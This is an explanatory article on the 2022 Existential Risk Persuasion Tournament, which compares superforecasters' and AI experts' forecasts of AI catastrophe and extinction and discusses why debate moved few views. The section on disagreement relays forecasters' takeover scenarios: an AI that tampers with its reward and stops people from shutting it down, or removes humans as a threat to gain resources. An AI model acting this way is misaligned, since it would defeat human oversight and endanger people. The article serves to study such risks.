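# Superforecasters and AI experts on the probability of AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100

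## What was the tournament, and what did it ask about AI?

In October 2022, the median superforecaster in a large forecasting tournament gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance.

Both figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI and other existential risks, which are dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. The organisers asked everyone for probabilities and paid them to argue well, but the arguments hardly changed anyone's mind.

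*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with one of the two people who conceived the project. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director of the institute. The other was the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters. They applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. COVID-19 had made pandemics vivid, and the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a widely cited table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare with one person's estimates, and the scattered estimates they found used definitions of AI harm that ranged from annoyance to extinction. They spent about six months writing their own definitions.

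The organisers also had a scientific purpose. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they wanted to learn whether people with opposed views could persuade one another, and whether skill at short-range forecasting is associated with any particular view of the long-range risks.

### Who took part

The XPT had 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the institute's posts reverse the two numbers, including the account of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. That must be a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions according to the same post.

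The superforecasters had earned the name in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, where over a year or two they did well on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The organisers invited many of them personally and posted on the forum they use. To recruit experts, the organisers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

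Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI, so the 12% is the median answer of about 30 people. The rest worked on other risks, and some fields had even fewer experts; Karger recalled roughly ten nuclear specialists. Karger called the whole group a convenience sample, meaning it was made up of people willing to take part rather than chosen at random from any profession.

Because people chose whether to take part, the sample may have been biased in more than one direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may worry more than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may also have stayed out, preferring to spend fifty hours reducing a risk rather than forecasting it. Karger gave this second possibility less weight, because the experts' answers resembled those in earlier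 expert surveys.

However, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the tournament's full report as quoted by readers in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them have long ranked AI among the gravest dangers. The 42% covers experts in all fields, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower, but it is a reason not to treat the AI experts' median forecast as the view of AI researchers in general.

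### Four stages

Each participant first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams, and the expert teams mixed specialists from different fields. Team members discussed the questions, mostly in written comment threads, and could revise their forecasts.

In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the mixed team debated the questions again before its members submitted new individual forecasts. In the last stage, the teams saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could update once more (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). People usually quote the XPT forecasts from the end of this process.

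Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions on topics like the cost of the largest AI training run, and some people answered all 45. At every stage the organisers asked participants to give reasons for their forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words, and each team summarised its members' arguments in a document called a rationale.

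The tournament typically took each participant dozens of hours, and 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger regarded the dropouts as a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds between the first stage and the last, and a smaller one for the level of the forecasts.

### What the organisers paid for

The organisers promised participants between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on engagement and accuracy. Behind that range lay three different kinds of reward.

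For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the institute put money in escrow and promised to pay bonuses once the answers were known. It used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they actually believe. The Brier score, a common example, gives a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, which is the lowest possible. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25.

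Persuasion earned money separately. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

Neither device helps with a question about 2100, because few people in 2022 would think harder for a payment due 78 years later, and nobody would be alive to be paid if a forecast of human extinction came true. For questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

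An invented case shows the steps. The question is whether a supervolcano will erupt by 2100.

1. Ana gives her own probability, 6%.
2. She then predicts the median answer of the superforecasters, for which she guesses 2%, and the median answer of the experts, for which she guesses 9%. She cannot see either group's answers.
3. The organisers collect everybody's own probabilities and work out the two medians, which turn out to be 3% and 10%.
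4. Ana has missed each median by one percentage point. Ben, who guessed 6% for both groups, has missed by three points and four. Ana earns more than Ben.

Ana's own 6% does not affect her payment, and the same was true in the XPT. Hadshar lists incentives among the features that set the tournament apart from ordinary surveys, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants were not paid for their own beliefs on the long-run questions, and that the institute's report concentrates on those beliefs. The 2.13% and the 12% come from these unpaid answers. The money still encouraged participants to study the questions and each other's reasoning.

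Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why asking people to predict other people's forecasts could produce useful forecasts. They trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to entrants in a beauty contest who win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. People in such a game can coordinate on any answer, including a round number chosen without much thought, so the target group has to be chosen carefully. If a forecaster must predict the median forecast of a capable group that is also working hard on the question, and she cannot collude with its members, her best strategy is to work out what a careful person would conclude. If she had to predict the answer of a random passer-by in New York, to use Karger's example, she would only learn to say 50%. The method also gives feedback within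 days, but its designers call it a silver standard and advise caution because it is an imperfect substitute for measuring accuracy about real events.

Experiments give limited support to reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups to forecast questions that would soon have answers. One group gave its opinion without being paid for accuracy, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for correctly predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that these people were predicting a separate and more skilled group, which gives a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting one's equals would. In the XPT, superforecasters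 were partly predicting one another. They scored better than the experts, but Hadshar points out that this was only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have discussed forecasting together for years. No experiment has yet shown that good reciprocal scores go with accurate forecasts over several decades.

### What the AI questions asked

The tournament's question about AI catastrophe was one of several with a similar structure. It set the threshold at more than 10% of humans dying within five years. The nuclear version, which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reproduces, used the same threshold. Forecasters gave the probability that nuclear incidents would "be the cause of death, within a 5-year period", of "more than 10% of humans alive at the beginning of that period". They answered for the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100.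 Clancy prints two questions on pathogens with the same structure but a threshold of 1%.

With a world population of about eight billion in 2022, that means some 800 million deaths, more than ten times the toll of the Second World War. The extinction question asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each of the same three dates. Almost any outcome that met this condition would also count as a catastrophe, so adding the two probabilities would count those outcomes twice.

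Each figure is cumulative, so it gives the chance that the event happens at any time up to the date. If a forecaster says 3% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, the 8% includes the 3%, which leaves five percentage points for the years after 2050. A consistent forecaster's figures therefore never fall as the date moves later.

The group figures are medians, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. When most of the probabilities are small, a single high answer can distort the mean. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is nearly 11%, almost entirely because of the person who said 50%. The drawback is that the median doesn't show that anyone gave such a high answer, even if that person knows something the others don't.

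The format of a question can affect the estimates people give. In a companion survey of the public, the institute found that asking for the probability of extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. Replying to readers of the announcement, an institute employee expected a much weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a guess, so the smallest figures from the XPT deserve some caution.

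Both definitions exclude some of the outcomes people fear from AI. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left most people alive, that would not count under either question. A disaster that killed 5% of humanity would not count as a catastrophe, nor would one that killed far more people over many decades. Ord's book uses a wider concept, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a lasting loss of control. Ord put the chance of such an outcome from AI at 10% by 2120. The XPT figures for extinction are much lower. Ord's wider definition and later date may explain part of the difference, but it is unclear how much.

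### When the forecasts date from

Forecasters in the XPT stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They therefore made all their forecasts before most of the public, and many specialists in other fields, had used a capable language model.

The institute published the results in July 2023 as a 754-page working paper. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) then published an 18-page version of the initial results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. It reports the same forecasts, made in 2022.

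## How much risk did each group see by each date, and how much after 2050?

When the tournament closed in October 2022, the AI experts' median forecasts were higher than the superforecasters' for both catastrophe and extinction at all three dates. Hadshar gives the figures below, which are based on 88 superforecasters and on 30 AI experts for catastrophe and 29 for extinction.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
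|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither group saw much risk before 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by then at 0.0001%, or one in a million, which was a quarter of the chance they gave to extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid or a supervolcano. By 2100, they considered extinction from AI almost ninety times as likely as extinction from natural causes.

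For later dates, the gap between the two groups' forecasts is smaller as a ratio but larger in percentage points. The experts' median probability of catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 7 times for 2050 and 6 times for 2100. For extinction, the ratios were 200, 37 and 8. In percentage points, the gap grows from 0.34 to 4.3 to 9.9 for catastrophe and from 0.02 to 1.1 to 2.6 for extinction.

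For most practical purposes, the differences in percentage points matter more than the ratios. A catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths, so each percentage point of probability adds at least eight million expected deaths. At eight million per point, the groups differed by less than three million expected deaths for 2030 and almost eighty million for 2100. The large ratios for 2030 are very hard to test. The experts gave a 99.65% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe and the superforecasters gave 99.99%, so a decade without one would hardly be evidence for either group's forecast.

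### Before and after 2050

The figures are cumulative, so the risk after 2050 is the 2100 figure minus the 2050 figure. The superforecasters put 1.40 percentage points of their 2.13% catastrophe risk after 2050 (2.13 − 0.73), or about 66% of it. The AI experts put 7 of their 12 percentage points after 2050, or 58%.

A large share after 2050 is what one should expect, because most of the years are after 2050. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counts 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, and 50 of them come after 2050. A risk that stayed the same every year would therefore put roughly 64% of the total there. (For a total as high as 12% the benchmark is nearer 63%, since a world that has already had its catastrophe cannot have its first one later.)

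Clancy used the tournament's pandemic forecasts to calculate an annual risk for each period, and the same method works for AI. The chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe equals the chance of reaching 2050 without one, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one over the next fifty years. The AI experts' medians imply an 88% chance of avoiding a catastrophe through 2100 and a 95% chance through 2050. Dividing 0.88 by 0.95 gives 0.926 for the last fifty years, and the fiftieth root of 0.926 is 0.9985, so the risk after 2050 is about 0.15% a year.

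| Outcome and group | Points after 2050 | Share of the 2100 figure | Risk per year, 2031–2050 | Risk per year, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 1.40 | 66% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 7 | 58% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.35 | 92% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 1.9 | 63% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

Only the superforecasters' extinction risk is overwhelmingly concentrated in the second half of the century. Its yearly rate rises almost fivefold after 2050, while the other three rates drop by between a fifth and somewhat more than a third.

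The superforecasters place 66% of their catastrophe risk after 2050, slightly more than a constant yearly risk would give, but their yearly risk is still lower after 2050 than in the two decades before it. This is because they assign almost no risk to the first eight years. The years 2023 to 2030 make up a tenth of the period but hold less than 0.5% of the superforecasters' catastrophe risk and about 3% of the experts'. Nearly all the risk therefore falls in the remaining seventy years. Since 71% of those years come after 2050, a constant risk across them would place about 71% of the risk after 2050, somewhat more than the superforecasters' 66%.

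These drops are too small to show that either group expected the danger to peak before mid-century. Clancy found that most of the changes between periods in the pandemic forecasts were much smaller than the statistical noise in the medians, and called them weak evidence. The same caution applies to a fall from 0.24% to 0.15% based on thirty people's answers.

The fivefold rise in the superforecasters' extinction risk is harder to attribute to noise, and comparing the two outcomes helps explain it. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how often a group thought an AI catastrophe would leave almost everyone dead. For the AI experts, this is 22% by 2050 and 25% by 2100, compared with 4% and 18% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI disaster in the next few decades would very probably leave survivors, but that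 a later one might well not. Extinction makes up a quarter of the catastrophe risk they added for the years after 2050, almost the same proportion as for the experts.

### Why the shares are only indicative

All of these sums treat a group's medians as one person's forecasts, but the person with the median forecast for 2050 may not be the person with the median forecast for 2100. An example with three invented forecasters shows how large the resulting error can be.

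| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Own share after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1% | 1% | none |
| Dev | 0% | 4% | all |
| Erik | 5% | 5% | none |
| Median | 1% | 4% | none |

None of the three forecasters put 75% of their risk after 2050, and two put none there. The 75% comes from subtracting the median for 2050 (1%, Carla's answer) from the median for 2100 (4%, Dev's answer), which leaves three of the four points after 2050.

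Means would avoid the problem, since the difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual differences. Here the means are 2% and 3.3%, which places 40% of the risk after 2050. But the XPT had some very high answers, which would dominate a mean. Grilo looked at 163 participants' forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, from superforecasters and experts in every field. Grilo excluded seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, as unreasonable. Converted from Grilo's yearly rates into totals for the whole period, the remaining forecasts range from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, with a median of 1%.

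The AI experts disagreed even more about the near term. Their extinction forecasts for 2030 span roughly ten orders of magnitude, whereas most of their forecasts for 2100 are between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 200-fold gap between the groups for 2030 is therefore the least reliable of the ratios above.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the experts' and superforecasters' individual forecasts, with names removed, in *xpt-lib*, its package of data and code for reproducing the tournament's results. Anyone can use them to calculate how much of each person's risk by 2100 falls after 2050, as a share of the total, and then take the median of those shares. That would describe the typical forecaster, which subtracting the group medians cannot do.

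The medians also depend on which forecasters are counted. Not everyone answered the organisers' closing survey after the tournament, and Hadshar gives the medians of the same tournament forecasts for only those who did. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median is 0.38% among all 88 and 0.225% among the 78 who answered. The AI experts' median is 3% among all 29 and 2% among the 21 who answered.

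Clancy reproduces 95% confidence intervals from the tournament's full report, but they cover all causes together, not AI alone. For extinction by 2100 from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1%, with an interval from 0.55% to 1.23%, and the median of experts in all fields was 6%, with an interval from 3.41% to 10%. For catastrophe, the medians were about 9% and 20%, and again the intervals do not overlap. The gap between superforecasters and experts is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in who took part from each group. The intervals measure only how precisely the tournament estimated each group's median, not how sure individual forecasters were. For AI alone, the intervals are probably proportionally wider for the experts, because there were only about 30 AI experts.

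Uncertainty of this size makes most of the shares after 2050 imprecise. If the AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 had been 10% instead of 12%, with the same 2050 figure, their share after 2050 would have been 50%. If it had been 15%, the share would have been 67%. Their actual share of 58% is therefore too uncertain to distinguish from the 64% that a constant risk would give. The superforecasters' 92% for extinction is less sensitive, since even the lower total of 0.225% would give 87% with the same 2050 figure. With the original total, their 2050 median would have to be more than four times as high to bring the share down to 64%.

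### The forecasters who best predicted the others

One way to choose between the groups is to look at the people who did best at reciprocal scoring, the part of the tournament that rewarded predicting other people's forecasts. Hadshar reports separate medians for the top fifth of each group (16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts).

| Outcome and top fifth | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
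| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring forecasters in each group gave lower medians than their full group on nearly every question, and the difference was largest among experts. The best-scoring experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all experts. They put the chance of extinction at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts and 0.38% for all superforecasters. Their median for catastrophe by 2100 was less than twice that of the best-scoring superforecasters, while the medians of the full groups differed almost sixfold.

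The pattern also holds for extinction from any cause by 2100. According to Clancy, the top fifth of superforecasters put the probability at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%, while the top fifth of experts put it at 1.1% and the bottom fifth at 32%. Clancy takes this as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because people who can predict what both sides will say probably understand both sides' arguments, and those people were less worried.

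However, a good reciprocal score may simply reflect thinking like the group being predicted, since the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Comparing experts with each other partly avoids this problem, because all of them were predicting a group they did not belong to. But an expert who thought like a superforecaster would have found it easier to guess the superforecasters' low medians, without necessarily knowing more about AI.

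People also tend to assume that others share their views. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. If they were projecting their own views onto others, they would have lost reciprocal points for their high forecasts whether or not those forecasts were right.

The top fifth included five AI experts, so their median is one person's answer. Accuracy on the questions that have since resolved doesn't help to identify whom to trust either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between that accuracy and how much long-term risk a person saw. The top-fifth medians are a fairly weak reason to take the lower forecasts seriously.

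### AI compared with nuclear war

In October 2022 the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Their median probabilities for a nuclear catastrophe were 0.50% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. These were fifty times their median for AI by 2030, two and a half times by 2050 and a little under twice by 2100.

The superforecasters' AI risk starts at almost zero, while about an eighth of their nuclear risk falls before the end of 2030, as one would expect for a danger that already existed. That share is close to the tenth that a constant yearly risk would give. 54% of the nuclear risk falls after 2050.

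The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.001% chance of causing human extinction by 2030, ten times the chance they gave AI. But they considered AI the greater extinction risk by 2050 (0.03% against 0.01% for nuclear war) and by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%). They evidently thought that a nuclear war bad enough to kill 800 million people would almost always leave survivors.

This may partly explain why superforecasters wanted to spend more on AI than you would expect from their catastrophe figures. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of the money and the researchers' time in both surveys.

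Both groups also divided a hypothetical $50 billion among the risks, imagining a world in which nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. AI again came first with the experts and, in the opening survey, with the superforecasters. In the closing survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded given what others were already spending, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total.

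## Why did the two groups disagree, and why did neither move?

The superforecasters and the AI experts both wanted more money spent on AI risk, but they never came close to agreeing on how large the risk was. Their reasons appear in the team rationales, and Hadshar sorts the arguments by whether they support higher or lower forecasts. Superforecasters and experts shared teams from the third stage on, so we can seldom tell which group an argument came from. One rationale credits an argument to "the team's AI expert", who said that an AI tampering with its own reward would expect people to intervene and would have to stop them from shutting it down.

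### Would advanced AI arrive in time?

Several teams recorded doubts that scaling (training the same kind of model with more data and computing power) would ever produce AGI. On this view, AGI needs at least one more scientific breakthrough, and nobody can predict when it will come. Forecasters also pointed to the field's record of failed predictions, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One team added that criminals and hostile states would slow AI down by attacking it, for instance by poisoning the data that models learn from.

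Forecasters on the other side cited recent systems such as the language model GPT-3, which could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. One forecaster argued that most machine-learning researchers in 2012 would have thought it very unlikely that anyone would build Google's language model PaLM, or the program-writing system AlphaCode, by 2022.

These arguments mainly concern when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it twenty years later than others do may think it just as dangerous and assign the same risk to later years. But the tournament's figures exclude any risk after 2100, so a disagreement about when AGI will arrive can look like a disagreement about how dangerous it is.

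### Could it kill so many people, and would it?

Most of the other arguments concern the number of people who would have to die. One team thought the most common argument against AI extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another counted two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone are twice the number of survivors that the extinction question allowed. A third team compared such people to raccoons, arguing that a hostile AI would have no reason to hunt them down. Forecasters also expected the nuclear powers to fight back while the AI was still trying to gain control of mines and chip factories.

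Those who replied named pathogens, nuclear weapons and self-replicating nanobots, and added that a self-improving AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of. An AI also might not need to hunt people down. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill even people living in the Sahara.

The argument from remote populations counts against extinction far more than against catastrophe, because an AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching those populations. That fits the superforecasters' view that an AI disaster before 2050 would almost always leave survivors. It doesn't explain why they thought later disasters were more likely to cause extinction, unless they expected later systems to have much better weapons.

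Doubters also asked what an AI would gain from harming people. One team suggested that it would rather control humans as a resource, and another argument was that it could find far more raw material in space. Others replied that an AI could harm people without malice, because it will usually do better, whatever its goal, if nobody can switch it off and it has more resources. It might therefore remove people as a threat or use up what they need to live. Several AI systems might also fight one another and kill people in the process.

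Whether an AI would act like this depends partly on whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some forecasters expected safety research to keep growing and AI systems to keep one another in check. Others thought safety was falling behind. As evidence, one team cited a Hypermind forecasting tournament in which forecasters underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team admitted that this was an isolated example. If safety research needs time, early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, and a forecaster who expects AGI soon should also give a higher total risk.

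Lower forecasts often assumed that people would keep AI away from dangerous systems. One forecaster saw no reason to connect AI to nuclear weapons, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays and faster decisions would add nothing. Another team expected the opposite, because armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack. People might also hand over control gradually for convenience, which would make the danger grow over decades. But one team worried that AGI might appear unexpectedly when somebody quadrupled the size of a model, in which case most of the danger would come soon after AGI.

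### How much of the gap is about AGI timing?

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but the difference on near-term questions was modest. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on a later project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030.

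Forecasts of AGI depended heavily on how it was defined. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. The survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change, and they gave that only a 13% chance by 2070.

In the same survey, respondents estimated how likely human extinction would be if AGI did arrive by 2070. They also estimated it under a second condition, "transformative AI", meaning a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar compares these estimates with the tournament forecasts of the same respondents (78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts).

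| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Expecting AGI later can't be the only reason the superforecasters' figures are low, because the two groups still disagree when both assume AGI by 2070. The experts' forecast for 2100 is nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it, while the gap grows from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their forecast would have been 1%, half the 2% that the experts gave without assuming AGI by then.

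A longer time horizon narrows the gap between the groups much more. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 3%, with two of those three percentage points falling after 2100. The experts put it at 7%, with only one point after 2100. The superforecasters seem to have expected a long interval between AGI and any extinction it might cause.

The wording of the survey weakens the comparison with the tournament. The tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI, but the survey's question didn't name a cause, so anyone who read it literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields, so some of the apparent effect of AGI may come from the change in the question.

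The experts' lower figure for transformative AI looks odd, since such growth would presumably require very powerful AI. A participant in the later project suggested that the figure is lower because, if humanity has survived a year of such growth, AGI has probably arrived without killing everyone.

### Why months of argument changed so little

Karger and colleagues consider the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who methodically weigh evidence and update their probabilities. They find it less puzzling if people with limited time and attention looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

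That evidence has another possible explanation. A person who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give moderate short-range forecasts and high long-range ones. The evidence also concerns only the most worried participants, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

Participants often blamed the quality of the discussion. Commenters on Hadshar's post quote several who had written about it elsewhere, though these are anecdotes from a handful of teams. One participant said that only about a third of the group took part in the debate, and that a teammate thought existential catastrophe impossible unless God decided on it. Another remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. But a third participant found that the best discussions came late in the tournament, after many people had lost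 interest.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote a fuller account. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey thought most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks. The debate covered 59 questions, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human ability. Many superforecasters thought the recent progress was the same hype that had disappointed people before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why it might not be. McCluskey had one clear success, with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation,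 the doubter began to think the problem might be solvable.

McCluskey also noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. A participant from the opposite camp complained that most of the worried people understood the subject only superficially. If both are right, few people in the tournament could have changed an informed opponent's mind.

### Did selection or anchoring produce the gap?

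Another reader of Hadshar's post argues that the experts' high figures came partly from who they were and what they had read. Experts were more than four times as likely as superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. The tournament also gave everyone seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The reader suspects that superforecasters are better at resisting anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

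Anchoring can explain the gap only with that last assumption, because the superforecasters saw the same list and still arrived at 0.38% for extinction. Anchoring may also have lowered some forecasts. A participant who put AI extinction at 22% thought that many others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and had not wanted to go above it.

Another participant was suspicious of a method that many people had copied from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith split the path to disaster into steps, gave each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. If people can't picture the steps clearly, their estimates for each one may drift towards 50%, and the answer then depends mostly on how many steps there are. For example, six steps at 60% each multiply to just under 5%.

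Selection bias is harder to dismiss. The experts' figures matched those in earlier surveys, but people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer those surveys too. The reader notes that only 17% responded to a large one in 2022. Two reviews of the working paper, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*, also mention the choice of experts and the framing of the questions, according to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the working paper with the journal version.

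Others replied that the experts might know more about AI. Superforecasters do well in geopolitics, where everyone has a passable understanding of the subject and past cases supply base rates, but AI lacks both of these advantages. The first reader answered that extinction by AI is partly a geopolitical question, because humanity would have to lose a struggle, and that a specialist in language models has no special knowledge of weapons or war. Both points have some merit, because expertise in AI helps most with predicting when AGI will arrive and much less with judging whether a hostile system could win.

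### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people and more time for each argument. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics from the XPT who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had argued their case well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

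The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Participants also forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

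The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could state the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to have caused the disagreement. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted real demonstrations of danger before they trusted a long theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

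A concerned participant said that to the sceptics "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must happen together to cause it, while to the concerned group "non-extinction looks conjunctive". If extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five separate successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 41%. Both calculations look reasonable, and the choice between them matters more than the numbers in either. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's best points omitted this argument, so the sceptics may have understood the other side less fully than it seemed.

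The difficulty of killing the last survivors explained little of the disagreement. The two groups' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

Another objection is that the organisers chose the sceptics for their scepticism, so the sceptics' refusal to move is weak evidence about superforecasters in general. Defenders of the project replied that the XPT's superforecasters, who were not chosen for their views on AI, had hardly moved either. Academics who work with their opponents also often don't report a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

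### How little the next few years could settle

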